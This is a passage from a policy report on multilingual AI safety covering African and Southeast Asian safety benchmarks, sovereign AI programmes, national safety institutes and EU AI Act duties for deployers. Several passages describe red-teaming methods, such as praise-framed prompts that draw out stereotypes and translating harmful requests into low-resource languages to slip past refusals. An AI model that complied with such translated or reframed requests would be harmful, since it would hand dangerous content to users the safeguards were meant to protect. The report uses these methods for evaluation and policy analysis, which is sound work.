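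AfriGuard at least gives developers and deployers something to use. Azime and colleagues found its small filter, which has 270 million parameters, competitive with models up to 30 times larger. A filter that small could run on an ordinary computer, so the charity could test it on a sample of its own Hausa messages without renting expensive processors.

The AfriGuard team also fine-tuned a small Cohere model, Tiny Aya Earth, on AfriGuard's prompts and answers, which raised its F1 score for labelling prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 per cent. The model also refused properly more often and gave fewer garbled answers. One AfriGuard author works at Cohere Labs, so the company should hear about the method easily. Most regional teams have no such link. When Azime and colleagues surveyed native speakers and local technologists for the readiness report, very few could name an active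 collaboration between universities and industry.

To show that a benchmark had led to a fix, a developer would have to publish its model's Hausa scores from before and after the change, preferably on questions it had not trained on. Public questions are risky because a model can learn the expected answers without becoming safer on anything else. A university in Kano could keep a few hundred questions private and test each new version of a model on them.

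The GSMA could set an example, since it supports the development of both models and tests. Tech-ish's *GSMA launches Swahili AI reasoning model at MWC 2026* (2026) reports that the GSMA introduced a Swahili model in March. About 1,400 items in the GSMA's safety benchmark, a third of the total, are in Swahili. The GSMA could run these items on the model, have Swahili speakers grade the answers, and publish the failures and fixes.

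## National AI programmes and safety institutes

African researchers often depend on foreign grants that don't mention safety, which makes their own governments a possible source of money for safeguards. Many governments now spend heavily on sovereign AI, partly because they worry that foreign models handle local languages badly and reflect foreign values. But a state can have the chips and a national model and still be unable to correct dangerous answers.

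### The four parts of sovereignty

Sovereignty over an AI system has four parts: control of computing, of data, of the model and of its operation. Suppose Nigeria's health ministry ran its own Hausa assistant and a nurse reported the rat-poison answer. Each part would let the ministry do something different about it:

| Part | What the state controls | What it could do about the answer |
|---|---|---|
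| Computing | Chips and data centres | Run or retrain a model without a foreign supplier's consent, if it also has the weights |
| Data | Training text and users' messages | Check whether the text ever used the poison's name correctly, and look for similar errors in past conversations |
| Model | The weights, with the right to modify them | Train the model to recognise the name |
| Operation | Instructions, filters, records and human review | Add a rule or a filter, or suspend the service |

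A ministry that controls how an AI system operates can find most errors and block many of them. To change how the model itself responds, the ministry also needs the weights, but not its own data centre. Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two graphics processors, which a ministry could rent. Owning chips matters more when a foreign supplier might cut off the service.

The original training data would help explain why the model mistook a poison for a locust, but the ministry could add correct examples without seeing that data. The ministry would need Hausa speakers to notice the error and write the examples, and none of the four parts provides those speakers.

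### What American companies sell as sovereignty

Governments buy much of this control from American companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University brief, reviews what five of these companies sell.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories. National telecoms companies often run them. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects by June 2026. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, from sovereign AI. It also offers open-weight models and software for training them on local data. A state could use these to change a model's safeguards as well as run the model.

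Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell sovereign cloud computing in three forms:

1. The American company runs the cloud, but the customer gets extra controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold the encryption keys and make their data unreadable to Microsoft.
2. A local organisation runs the cloud with the American company's technology, to keep foreign authorities from demanding the data. AWS has a European variant that it owns itself and staffs with EU residents.
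3. The cloud runs on separate machines, sometimes with no internet connection, mostly for defence and other critical uses.

All three protect information or keep a service running. They could stop a foreign court from reading a pregnant woman's messages, but they would not correct the assistant's wrong answer to her about rat poison. Errors might even last longer in a disconnected system, because the developer cannot send it a correction directly.

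The OpenAI for Countries programme offers local versions of ChatGPT and, in some places, local data centres. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 projects under the programme. Customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. A country that lacks money may provide data instead, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language. The data could improve the model's Icelandic, but Iceland would still need OpenAI to fix a safeguard inside the model.

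Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often change what a country depends on without ending its dependence. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips may have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to a competitor's. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved a large data-centre project in Britain. *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (Business Today, June 2026) made a similar case for national control, citing a restriction on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

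Most local suppliers still adapt American open-weight models, and all those in the brief rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-weight models as one way to reduce dependence. This is good advice for safeguards too, because a state could repair its own copy of a model. However, the brief draws mainly on public announcements, so it shows the control that companies offer customers and does not show whether any customer has used it to make a model safer.

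### Singapore's model and safety test

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Recent versions build on Google's Gemma, so Singapore, like Qatar, has chosen localization. Singapore has also paid for a substantial safety test.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* comes from researchers at AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC, a research institute in Thailand. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the work through an initiative for national language models. The benchmark covers eight languages: English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The team hired 50 annotators at $18 an hour and kept only those who passed a test. Its 21,640 samples (13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers) come in three sets:

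1. For the general set, the team took 600 items from English safety tests, put them through Google's translation software and had people correct the results.
2. For a set of everyday cultural questions, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them.
3. For a set on local taboos, the team listed things that people should not do in each country, then wrote requests for content that encouraged or misrepresented them. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and four annotators labelled each pair.

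The team scored filters on how well they ranked harmful items above harmless ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On average, filters scored 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English. They performed well on the everyday set, where a prompt might mention a local festival but had a clear intent. On the taboo set, their scores for prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general set, in both English and the regional languages.

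The English versions were just as hard, so most of that fall reflects a context gap rather than a language gap. Some of it may also come from the scoring, because random guessing on this measure earns a score equal to the share of harmful items, and the taboo set has fewer prompts that count as harmful. The fall for answers, where more items count as harmful, was only 21 points.

The researchers also instructed three models to consider the norms of the country concerned. On prompts about taboos in the regional languages, SEA-LION gained 7.3 points, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 lost 2.7. This suggests that a model needs training on text about a culture before such an instruction helps. The result is the best evidence here that a regional model can improve a safeguard. However, the researchers did not test the instruction on plain Gemma, Google's original model, so part of the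 gain may come from Gemma itself. AI Singapore also helped to build both SEA-LION and the test.

Annotators disagreed more about cultural topics than about ordinary harms. For example, they were split on whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Only insulting the family is illegal. The team labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive". Its main results counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive answers as harmful, so a filter could score better by blocking answers that contained lawful criticism. The team also published scores without the sensitive items, which are a better guide for a deployer worried about censorship.

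Other researchers have already used the benchmark. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a family of filters for Southeast Asia and tests them on it.

### The red-teaming challenge

The stereotype exercise that the Frontier Model Forum cites was a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a system fail. Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised it in late 2024 with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants tested four models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as one of the largest public exercises of its kind on models already in use.

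The most detailed results come from a half-day session with 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that they elicited 1,335 biased answers. Beforehand, they had worked with research institutes in their own countries to choose the main kinds of bias. India added caste to the standard categories, and South Korea added physical appearance.

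The specialists wrote as ordinary users, not attackers, and 86.1 per cent of their successes took a single prompt. Questions that invited praise of a group worked particularly well. Models that might refuse to name a country's ugliest people would say which South Korean province had the prettiest people, an answer that a filter for insults would probably miss.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes and English for 30.6 per cent. Participants may have made more attempts in their own languages or written better prompts in them, so these shares are not failure rates. IMDA treats the findings as indicative. Its summary gives no results by model, so it doesn't show whether SEA-LION did better than the other three models, from Anthropic, Meta and Cohere.

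IMDA ran the challenge again in 2026, this time to test whether applications leaked private data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. For the charity in Kano, a leak could reveal a patient's pregnancy even if every medical answer was correct.

### India's budget

India's much larger programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a published budget breakdown. Rajya Sabha (2025), a record from the upper house of India's parliament, lists a five-year total of ₹10,371.92 crore. A crore is 10 million, so this is about $1.15 billion at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar.

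| Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The only part of the budget for India's national AI programme reserved for safety was 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingency. Total spending on safeguards is probably higher, because companies that build models with public funding may spend some of it on them.

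Spending has also been much slower than the headline figure implies. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. With the ₹19 crore spent in 2024–25, the three-year sum is less than a fifth of the five-year total.

India's government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved more than 9.3 million hours of processor time by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint that put model builders' share of committed computing subsidies at 83 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for researchers, students and fellows.

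Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan see this as a sign that independent researchers struggle to get access. They may be right, but people who build safety tests also need less computing. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) gives the price of subsidised processors as about ₹65 an hour, so 100 hours to fine-tune a small filter would cost ₹6,500, or about $72. Sahdev argues that India should spend less on chips, which get cheaper every year, and more on language data, which doesn't. The argument applies even more strongly to safety tests, because their main cost is paying people who speak the language.

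India could afford a test in all 22 of its scheduled languages (those the constitution lists). If each language took 2,000 hours of work at the $18 an hour that the Singapore-funded team paid, the test would cost $792,000, or about ₹7.1 crore. That is roughly a third of the safety budget and 0.16 per cent of the computing budget.

The safety money has gone to a few research projects. In one round, the government selected five of more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). By February 2026 it had selected 13 projects in all, on subjects such as reducing bias and auditing algorithms. If they shared the whole safety budget equally, each would receive about ₹1.6 crore, leaving nothing for a safety institute.

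The Indian government also runs AI services. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers about a benefits scheme, in 11 regional languages. The document gives no error rate for any language. If one answer in 1,000 were misleading, farmers would get more than 20 misleading answers a day.

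An Indian-controlled supplier may still offer models whose safeguards were developed abroad. The Indian government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model, and the company has since announced a service that will also run open-weight models from China. Those models will come with whatever safeguards their Chinese developers trained into them. Because Sarvam will have the weights, it could test and strengthen those safeguards in Indian languages.

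### South Korea and the comparison

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the South Korean government selected five competing teams of public and private partners to build national models, and gave them money, computing power and help with data centres. South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which took part in the joint testing exercise led by Singapore.

| | Singapore | India | South Korea |
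|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | A research fund for national language models, which also paid for a safety test | ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, with 0.2% reserved for safety | Money, computing and data-centre support for five teams |
| Models | SEA-LION, with recent versions based on Google's Gemma | 20 proposals, including Sarvam's | National models from the five teams |
| Published safety tests | SEA-SafeguardBench, RabakBench and the red-teaming challenge | Took part in Singapore's challenge, in English and Hindi | Korean tests in the joint exercise and in Singapore's challenge |
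| People for safety work | A safety institute, a regulator and university teams | 13 projects and an institute that the government was still setting up in February 2026 | An AI Safety Institute |

Singapore has the smallest population of the three but the strongest record of published multilingual safety tests. It gave particular organisations the job of testing and paid native speakers to help them. Lack of money does not explain India's weaker record, because India's total budget is far bigger than such tests require.

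### What a safety institute adds

A public institute can keep a permanent team with secure computers, deal with developers on the state's behalf and advise regulators. A ministry can fund and regulate AI, but it may have no staff who can test a model, and it may have a conflict of interest if it bought the model. A university can run the tests, but its grants end and its students leave, and companies may be reluctant to give it an unreleased model or dangerous test questions.

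An institute cannot make a company fix anything unless the law gives it that power. Its independence also matters. India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also selects and subsidises model builders, so staff who found that a national model gave dangerous answers in Assamese would have to report a failure by their own organisation's programme. A separate budget and a rule requiring the institute to publish its findings would help protect them.

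It is also unclear how much of the Indian institute exists. IndiaAI, the government body running the mission, describes it as established, with a central hub and partners in universities, companies and ministries. The government's February briefing says that India "is establishing" it, and official guidelines say it should have "adequate resources" for its work. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one. India seems to have a design and some funded projects, but not yet an institute that could negotiate with a frontier developer.

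The design suits the country because no single office could employ enough testers for 22 languages, and a university in Assam would know local dangers better than officials in Delhi. The hub would still need its own staff to check the partners' work and make sure developers received the results.

### The international network and Kenya

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the European Union. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya is the only African member, and India is not on the list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute.

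The network's members run joint tests, compare methods and share tools. They met in Seoul in July 2026, when the network completed its first guidance on good practice. Common methods make one institute's results more useful to another, but guidance does not require developers to fix anything.

Kenya's clearest result from membership is its part in the joint exercise, which tested two models in Kiswahili and found large differences between them. Those results could also help deployers in Tanzania and Uganda. Singapore led the exercise, so Kenya's participation does not show that it has enough staff to run such tests regularly. A better sign of that capacity would be a Kenyan team that chose its own questions, tested each major new model and published the scores.

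### Regional pooling or national control

IMDA argues that no single party can test every language and culture, so countries need a common method that lets them rely on each other's results. Sharing a method also saves money. If nine countries each spent $100,000 designing their own method and $50,000 on local writers, they would spend $1.35 million in total. With one shared design, they would spend $550,000.

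Tools built for one country may also work poorly across its region. LionGuard 2, the filter that Singapore's government uses, averaged 72.7 on SEA-SafeguardBench's general prompts in the regional languages, compared with 90.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Its developers designed it for Singapore, and Thailand could not adopt it as is.

The countries least able to build a safety benchmark alone can also miss out on a shared one. SEA-SafeguardBench leaves out Laos, Cambodia, Brunei and East Timor because the team found no annotators there who met its requirements, which included passing an English test. The pooled effort also depends on Singapore, its main funder. If Singapore stopped paying, Myanmar would probably struggle to keep the Burmese part up to date.

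The case for national control is strongest where countries disagree about what counts as harm or where someone must enforce a fix. A panel in Singapore should not decide what Thais may say about their monarchy, and only Thailand's government can require a hospital there to suspend a faulty AI assistant. But a government that controls the definitions can also use them to protect itself, as the debate over Gulf models shows. Many countries also have too few specialists to staff their own institute.

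The red-teaming challenge offers a sensible compromise, in which the organisers shared the method and the models while specialists from each country decided which stereotypes mattered there. Malaysia and Singapore both tested in Malay but set their own priorities. Nigeria and Niger could divide the work on a Hausa test in the same way, sharing questions about poisons and medicines but writing separate ones about politics and emergency services. Neither country belongs to the international network, so each would first need to name an organisation to do the work and give it a budget.

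## Legal duties of organisations that deploy AI

A safety institute can find a dangerous answer, but a company or charity may ignore the finding unless a law requires it to act. The most detailed law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. Its heaviest duties, none of which apply yet, cover "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices and tools used to decide who gets public benefits.

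### What the EU has postponed

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves this timetable:

| Start date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers must work on their staff's AI literacy (softened in July 2026) |
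| 2 August 2026 | Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

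The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisors. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Many existing systems will also be exempt from the rules. A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator that switches its chat service to a newer model might lose the exemption, so it has a reason to keep the old model even if the new one handles Hausa better.

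### Providers, deployers and their data

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, according to the definition the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes.

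A hospital that buys a finished triage tool is a deployer. A charity that commissions a health assistant and runs it under its own name is a provider, even though it didn't train the model and doesn't charge for the service. People who text the assistant are neither providers nor deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official copy of the current text, requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom they intend the system to be used. The data must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". That wording fits the context gap, as when an assistant tells a woman to call an ambulance where none exists.

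However, the data has to reflect the setting only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, and the provider defines that purpose. If the provider's instructions describe an assistant for Italian-speaking patients, a test with no Hausa could still comply.

### The deployer's duties in use

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do. It doesn't mention language, but several of the duties would be hard to carry out in a Hausa service without Hausa speakers:

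| Duty | What it would probably mean for a Hausa service |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Do not offer Hausa if the instructions rule it out |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it | Employ a reviewer who reads Hausa and can stop the service |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it | Very little, because patients write the messages |
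| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk | Switch it off after the rat-poison answer |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Search earlier conversations for the same mistake |

Article 26 requires the deployer to immediately inform the provider after a serious incident, then any importer or distributor and the supervising authority, but it sets no deadline for fixing the problem. Speakers of low-resource languages often lack this kind of channel for reporting bad answers to someone who can fix them.

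Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, and only for the uses listed in the Act. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what could harm those groups, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to the authority. A hospital that named Hausa-speaking mothers as an affected group would struggle to describe the risks to them without testing the assistant in Hausa.

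A member state could make that test explicit. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may demand more from public deployers. If the argument is right, Italy could require its hospitals to check an assistant in each of their patients' main languages. It could not require every provider to test an assistant in Hausa before selling it, because the duties on providers are the same throughout the EU.

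### When a deployer becomes a provider

Deployers can take on the heavier set of duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system.
3. It changes the purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

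A clinic that turned a general chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients would meet the third condition. The original provider would then stop being responsible for that system, but since the Omnibus it would have to give the clinic technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Once the rules apply, a provider that withholds this help can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

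The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could add that sentence to its standard terms at no cost, but this would not always remove its own obligations. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, reports that excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

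Another part of Article 25, which is harder to avoid, requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider about information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A charity that built a high-risk assistant on an open-weight model might therefore need an agreement with a company it has never dealt with.

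A more basic weakness is that the duty to disclose failures covers only limitations the provider knows about. If a provider has never tested its model in Hausa, it has no known failures in that language to disclose.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model, as a rough test, if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone modifying it would need to train it on roughly 5 trillion to reach that threshold. Awarri used about 392 million tokens for N-ATLaS, less than a ten-thousandth of that amount.

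The computing-power threshold spares small teams a lot of paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of the effect on safety, because a regional team could weaken a model's safeguards with light fine-tuning that falls far below the threshold.

### No explicit duty to test in the users' language

None of these four articles requires a safety test in the language that users speak. Article 10 comes closest, by requiring representative data. If a provider's stated purpose is to advise Hausa-speaking women, a test set without Hausa would hardly represent them. A court or regulator would have to confirm that reading, or the missing standards could spell it out.

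The ban that started on 2 December 2026 may protect speakers of every language more directly. It covers systems that could foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of a real person without that person's consent, unless they have adequate measures to "reliably prevent" this. The European Union lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures, and providers must allow for foreseeable misuse. Translating a forbidden request is a well-known way to get around safeguards, so an image generator that refused such a request in English but complied in Hausa would probably break the law.

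That rule works because it specifies a result that does not depend on language. Lawmakers would find it much harder to write a similar rule for health advice, because they can define child abuse imagery precisely but cannot list every dangerous answer to an innocent question.

The Omnibus also makes it easier for deployers to look for unequal treatment, though it expressly does not oblige anyone to do so. They may now use sensitive personal data, such as health records or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases and no other data would do. A hospital could use such data to check whether patients of West African origin get worse advice.

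### An early proposal to fill the gap

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) proposed an explicit language duty in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, just after the Act became law. They tested five leading models of the time in the EU's 24 official languages. They used Google Translate to translate 100 harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. A small OpenAI model then labelled each answer as accepting the request, rejecting it or unclear.

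They used a standard statistical model to relate the chance of a harmful answer to each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text:

P(harmful answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log(share)))

A negative b means that harmful answers are more common in languages with less text. The value was −0.15 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both statistically significant. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in such models, the odds of a harmful answer from GPT-4o are about 1.4 times as high in a language with a tenth as much text as another. If the rate were 5 per cent in the language with more text, it would be about 7 per cent in the one with less.

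Kanepajs and colleagues found no significant relationship for the models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the five models rejected harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text. These results agree with later studies in which some developers' models were much more consistent across languages than others.

The tests were basic. Models accepted 19 of the harmful prompts in Latvian, but translation had made 2 of those harmless. No native speakers helped to write or check the prompts, and nobody compared the automatic labels with human judgments. But running all five models cost only $134.54. Professional translators and human graders would cost far more, but still very little for a company that spends over $100 million on a model.

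Kanepajs and colleagues recommended that developers of the most powerful models report how well the models work in the EU's 24 official languages, and how easily attackers can jailbreak them in any language. The EU's AI Office would enforce these reporting duties, and outside auditors would get deeper access to the models. Because no agreed benchmark existed, they wanted developers to publish results first and meet a required score later. They also called for surveys and citizens' juries on what the public wants from multilingual AI, and for public money and supercomputer time to support datasets and safety research.

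Neither of the two reporting duties would cover a Hausa speaker in Italy who asks a model a health question. Hausa is not an official EU language, so nobody would have to report how well the model answers such questions in it. The jailbreak results would include Hausa, but they would only show how the model handles attacks.

The EU has not written the main recommendation from Kanepajs and colleagues into the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and test them against attacks, but it names no languages, and the Omnibus did not change it. The EU does support language data, partly through an alliance of 16 member states, but that alliance existed before the proposal.

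### Rules in Asia, Africa and the Gulf

Few other governments impose duties as detailed as the EU's. South Korea and Vietnam have general AI laws. In Kenya, Nigeria and parts of the Gulf, many of the firmest duties come from data protection law. The table describes the laws as enacted and India's guidelines as published in November 2025.

| Place | Who counts as a deployer | What they must check | Who enforces it |
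|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Businesses that offer products or services using AI from a developer | Risks, human supervision and user protection for "high-impact" AI, including in healthcare | The science ministry, with fines of up to 30 million won |
| Vietnam | Organisations that use an AI system in professional, commercial or service work | Safe operation and human oversight; high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use | The science ministry, with other ministries |
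| India | No new legal category | Voluntary assessment of risks in Indian conditions | Existing regulators, under existing laws |
| Kenya | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Effects of high-risk data processing on people's rights | The data protection commissioner |
| Nigeria | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Effects of high-risk data processing on people's rights | The Nigeria Data Protection Commission |
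| Dubai's financial free zone | Organisations for which an autonomous system processes personal data | Whether the system handles the data fairly, openly and securely | The free zone's data protection commissioner |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The largest fine is about $20,000, which would be a greater burden for a charity than for a frontier developer. A more useful provision requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country whom the ministry can contact. The Act also divides roles differently from EU law. A Korean hospital that only uses another company's diagnostic tool may count as a user, with few duties of its own.

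Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and is closer to the EU model, with separate roles for developers, providers and deployers. Health AI systems already in operation have until September 2027 to comply. Neither law requires a separate safety test for each language that patients speak, so a service in Vietnam could pass a test in Vietnamese without being tested in Hmong.

India's government has decided against a new AI law for now. Its guidelines recommend that responsibility depend on each party's role and the level of risk, but a hospital that ignored them would not break any AI-specific rule. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 is also not binding, but the country's Data Protection Act of 2019 binds organisations that deploy AI.

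The Saudi Data and AI Authority has published ethical principles for organisations that develop or use AI. It also built the ALLaM models, so a citizen's complaint that ALLaM breached the principles would go to the agency that developed it.

Under data protection law, a service can be penalised for revealing a woman's pregnancy, but the law was not designed to stop the service from giving her dangerous advice in a private conversation.

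### The same assistant in Lagos and Milan

Suppose the charity runs its Hausa assistant from Lagos. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 treats health information as sensitive, so the charity must protect it and assess the risks of processing it. If hackers stole the messages, the charity would have to report the breach, but no similar duty clearly covers the rat-poison answer.

A woman harmed by that answer could sue the charity for negligence. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that this caused her illness. She could try to sue the foreign developer too, but she has no contract with it and its offices and records may be on another continent. In 2025, Nigerian legislators were considering a digital economy bill to give regulators more power over high-risk AI, including the power to fine its suppliers.

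If the Nigerian charity ran the same assistant for Hausa-speaking migrants in Milan, both it and an American developer could have duties to patients there under the EU's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. The developer would not owe those duties to patients in Lagos, even if it sold the same model there.

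The charity's legal duties in Milan depend on what the assistant does. If it only sends appointment times and general leaflets, it is probably not high-risk. The charity must tell users that they are talking to an AI system. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* gives August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The Hausa speakers need to be able to read the disclosure, so one in Italian would achieve little. The charity must also help its staff understand the system, which could include warning nurses that it is weaker in Hausa.

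If the assistant tells a woman whether her bleeding needs treatment, it may be a medical device. EU medical device law already applies, and it requires evidence that a device is safe for its intended use. Its language rule covers the device's instructions, and each country chooses which of the EU's official languages they must be in. The charity might therefore have to supply instructions in Italian but have no explicit duty to test the assistant's answers in Hausa.

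If the assistant triages emergency patients, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices fall under both the AI Act and EU medical device law.

| | Lagos | Milan in December 2026 | Milan under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Mainly what its contract promises | Information for organisations that build on its model | A written agreement to help the charity |
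| Charity, as provider | Data protection and reasonable care | The same, plus an AI notice and staff training | Representative data, technical documentation and an assessment before launch |
| Hospital that uses the assistant | Data protection and reasonable care | The same, plus staff training | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs, suspension and incident reports |
| Main enforcer | Data protection commission and courts | Italian authorities and courts | The same, with power to fine or withdraw the system |

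Under the high-risk rules, if a nurse at the Milan hospital reported the rat-poison answer, the hospital would have to suspend the assistant and notify the charity and the Italian authority. The charity could then use its written agreement with the developer to get help. A nurse in Lagos who saw the same answer would depend on the charity and the developer being willing to help.

Even in Milan, the AI Act would not entitle the woman to compensation. She would have to rely on other laws, including the new EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

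### Small organisations and work that only developers can do

Under EU law, a small charity may count as the provider of a medical AI system even if it cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model. Critics of deployer duties object that this gives small organisations work that only the developer can do.

Lawmakers have partly accepted the objection. The European Union concluded that compliance had been harder than expected and that strict literacy duties were a particular burden on smaller companies. It therefore softened those duties and let smaller providers submit simpler documentation. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls these changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

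The Act's fixed roles add to the difficulty. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than these roles. The Milan assistant could involve a model developer, a cloud company, a software contractor, a messaging app, the charity and a hospital. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on how responsibilities pass along this chain and what counts as a substantial modification. Without that guidance, a charity may have to pay a lawyer to find out which role it has.

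The best reply to the critics is that legal duties create demand for safety evidence. A hospital that cannot legally use an assistant without such evidence has to ask for it, and a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has a reason to provide it. If 30 services in Europe needed the same $90,000 Hausa test, they could split the cost at $3,000 each instead of waiting for one another to pay for it.

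Duties can also improve a small customer's bargaining position. The charity in Kano can only ask a developer for information, whereas a high-risk provider in Milan will be able to cite Article 25 and the fines that enforce it. But the developer can still refuse to sell to the charity, and the charity can drop Hausa, which would be the cheapest way to comply. Its patients might then ask the same questions of a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a health service in any language.

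No evidence yet shows which of these effects is stronger, because the high-risk duties have not started. For now, the objection is convincing for some duties and weak for others. Whoever runs the service should notice a dangerous answer, stop the service and report the fault. Explaining and repairing a closed model is the developer's job, so the Omnibus improves the law by requiring original providers to help.

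That help would be more useful if developers had to publish the languages in which they had tested each model's safeguards, as Kanepajs and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks. A developer that had never tested a model in Hausa could then no longer meet a request for known Hausa failures by saying it knew of none. The charity would know before launch whether the developer had tested the safeguards in Hausa or whether it would have to run the first tests itself.

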